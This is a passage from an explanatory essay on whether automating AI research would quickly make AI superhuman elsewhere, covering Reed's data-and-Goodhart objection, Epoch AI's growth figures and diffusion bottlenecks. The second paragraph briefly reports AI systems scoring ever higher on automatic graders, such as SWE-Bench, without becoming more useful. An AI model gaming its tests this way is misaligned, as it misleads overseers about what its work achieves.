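The case for premise 5 has so far assumed that AI systems would be as good at biology or engineering as at AI research. Tom Reed, a former GovAI researcher, thinks that even full automation of AI research would not quickly make AI superhuman at everything else. He argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) that AI systems get good at what they can practise, and that AI companies lack the data for their systems to practise most things.

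Coding is an exception because the work itself is text, and the internet holds an enormous amount of it. For most other work, the internet has descriptions and advice but no record of people doing it. Reed compares this to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. A better way of learning from little data would not help if the relevant data did not exist at all.

AI systems in a data centre would also struggle to tell whether they were improving at tasks they could not try. Even in coding, Reed notes, the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the SWE-Bench solutions that automatic graders accept. An isolated AI system that improved itself against such tests might score ever higher without becoming more useful. The essay's title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target.

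Reed thinks simulations cannot fully solve this, because some of the information does not exist until people act. For example, nobody can know exactly what customers will pay for a new product before offering it to them. Reed therefore expects AI to become superhuman in most fields only as companies use it throughout the economy, one field at a time.

Reed's objection is convincing for running a company or winning an election. It is less convincing for natural science, because a cell's response to a drug doesn't depend on whether anyone is selling it. An AI system with access to a laboratory could create its own practice problems and see the results. It would still have to wait for the cells to respond, so in biology Reed's objection is largely the same as the earlier one about slow experiments.

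Rapid progress in mathematics does not refute Reed either, since proofs, like programs, are text. A better test would be whether a model trained mainly on coding and AI research could soon run a chemistry laboratory as well as an experienced chemist. If it could, companies would not need to work on each field separately.

### Research or ordinary work?

Epoch AI questions whether AI would change the economy mainly through research. Between 1988 and 2022, US labour productivity, or output per hour of work, grew by about 1.9% a year. Around half of that came from giving workers more equipment and other capital. Total factor productivity, the part of growth that extra labour and capital cannot explain, rose by 0.8% a year. Epoch AI attributes half of this, 0.4 percentage points, to private and public research, which is only about a fifth of the growth in labour productivity.

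On these figures, if research contributed ten times as much and nothing else changed, labour productivity would grow by 5.5% a year. If research accounts for all of the 0.8 points, as some economists assume, growth would be 9.1%. Either rate would be extraordinary for a rich country, but only three to five times today's. Both figures are probably too low in the long run, because better technology also encourages companies to invest more.

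Automating ordinary work would raise output more than automating research. In the United States, 1% more labour raises output by about 0.6%, which Epoch AI thinks is around five times the effect of 1% more research. The country also spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. Even on assumptions much more favourable to research, the effect of research would be half that of labour.

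Epoch AI also expects AI to take over a large share of ordinary jobs before it can do all research, because scientists need so many different skills. AI has already automated some research work before some ordinary jobs. Agents write most of the code at Anthropic and prove famous theorems, while shops and estate agencies still depend on people. But Epoch AI's prediction is about automating all research, including laboratory work, and nothing has contradicted it yet.

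If Epoch AI is right, technology could still advance very fast, but a backlog of research ideas would contribute little. The speed would come mostly from AI systems working throughout the economy, for example by building the infrastructure that experiments need. Epoch AI thinks broad automation could eventually make the economy grow at least ten times as fast as it does today.

### What would count as very fast?

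People often mean different things by very fast technological progress, so it helps to attach numbers to it:

| Measure | Past pace | A possible mark for "very fast" |
|---|---|---|
| Total factor productivity | 0.8% a year in the US, 1988–2022 | 8% a year, a tenfold acceleration |
| Total output | Doubles every few decades | 20% a year, which doubles it in under four years |
| Time from invention to wide use | About 30 years for electric light or personal computers to reach half of households | A few years |

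The 20% mark for "explosive" growth comes from Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* The essay forecasts that AI will add 3 to 9 percentage points to annual growth in the near future, probably towards the lower end. Amodei describes 20% annual growth as a dream scenario for developing countries, with half of it coming from the spread of AI-accelerated technologies.

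A much smaller acceleration would still matter a great deal. Jones points out that raising productivity growth from 1.8% to 2.6% a year would multiply living standards by about 50 over 150 years, compared with about 15 at the old rate.

There is little sign of even this smaller change in the economy as a whole. Blekhman cites a study in which about 90% of firms said that AI had made no measurable difference to their productivity over the past three years. But firms could report the same thing shortly before a boom. The first commercial power station opened in 1882, but electricity did not overtake steam as the main source of power for American machines until 1920. Computers did not show up in the productivity statistics until the mid-1990s, and according to Kording and Marinescu, information technology never added more than about one percentage point a year to growth. If AI added clearly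 more than that, it would be the first good statistical evidence that AI is different from earlier technologies.

New ideas may also spread slowly for reasons that have little to do with research. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* draws on Fort and colleagues' finding that something other than a shortage of ideas is holding back firms' growth. It suggests possible causes including slower spread of ideas from leading firms to others, an ageing population that starts fewer companies, and large firms that use political connections to keep out competitors. More inventions would not remove any of these obstacles, but AI might ease some by making it cheaper to start a company or copy a good method.

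Forecasts for particular technologies could help answer the question sooner than national statistics will. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* proposes choosing a technology, stating exactly what the AI systems can do, and estimating how long those systems would take to develop it. Epoch AI says almost nobody is doing this. For a cancer drug, researchers could list the experiments that must run in sequence and estimate how long each would take with perfect planning and unlimited equipment. The total would show how much of today's delay AI could remove and how much comes from waiting for cells to grow and patients to recover.
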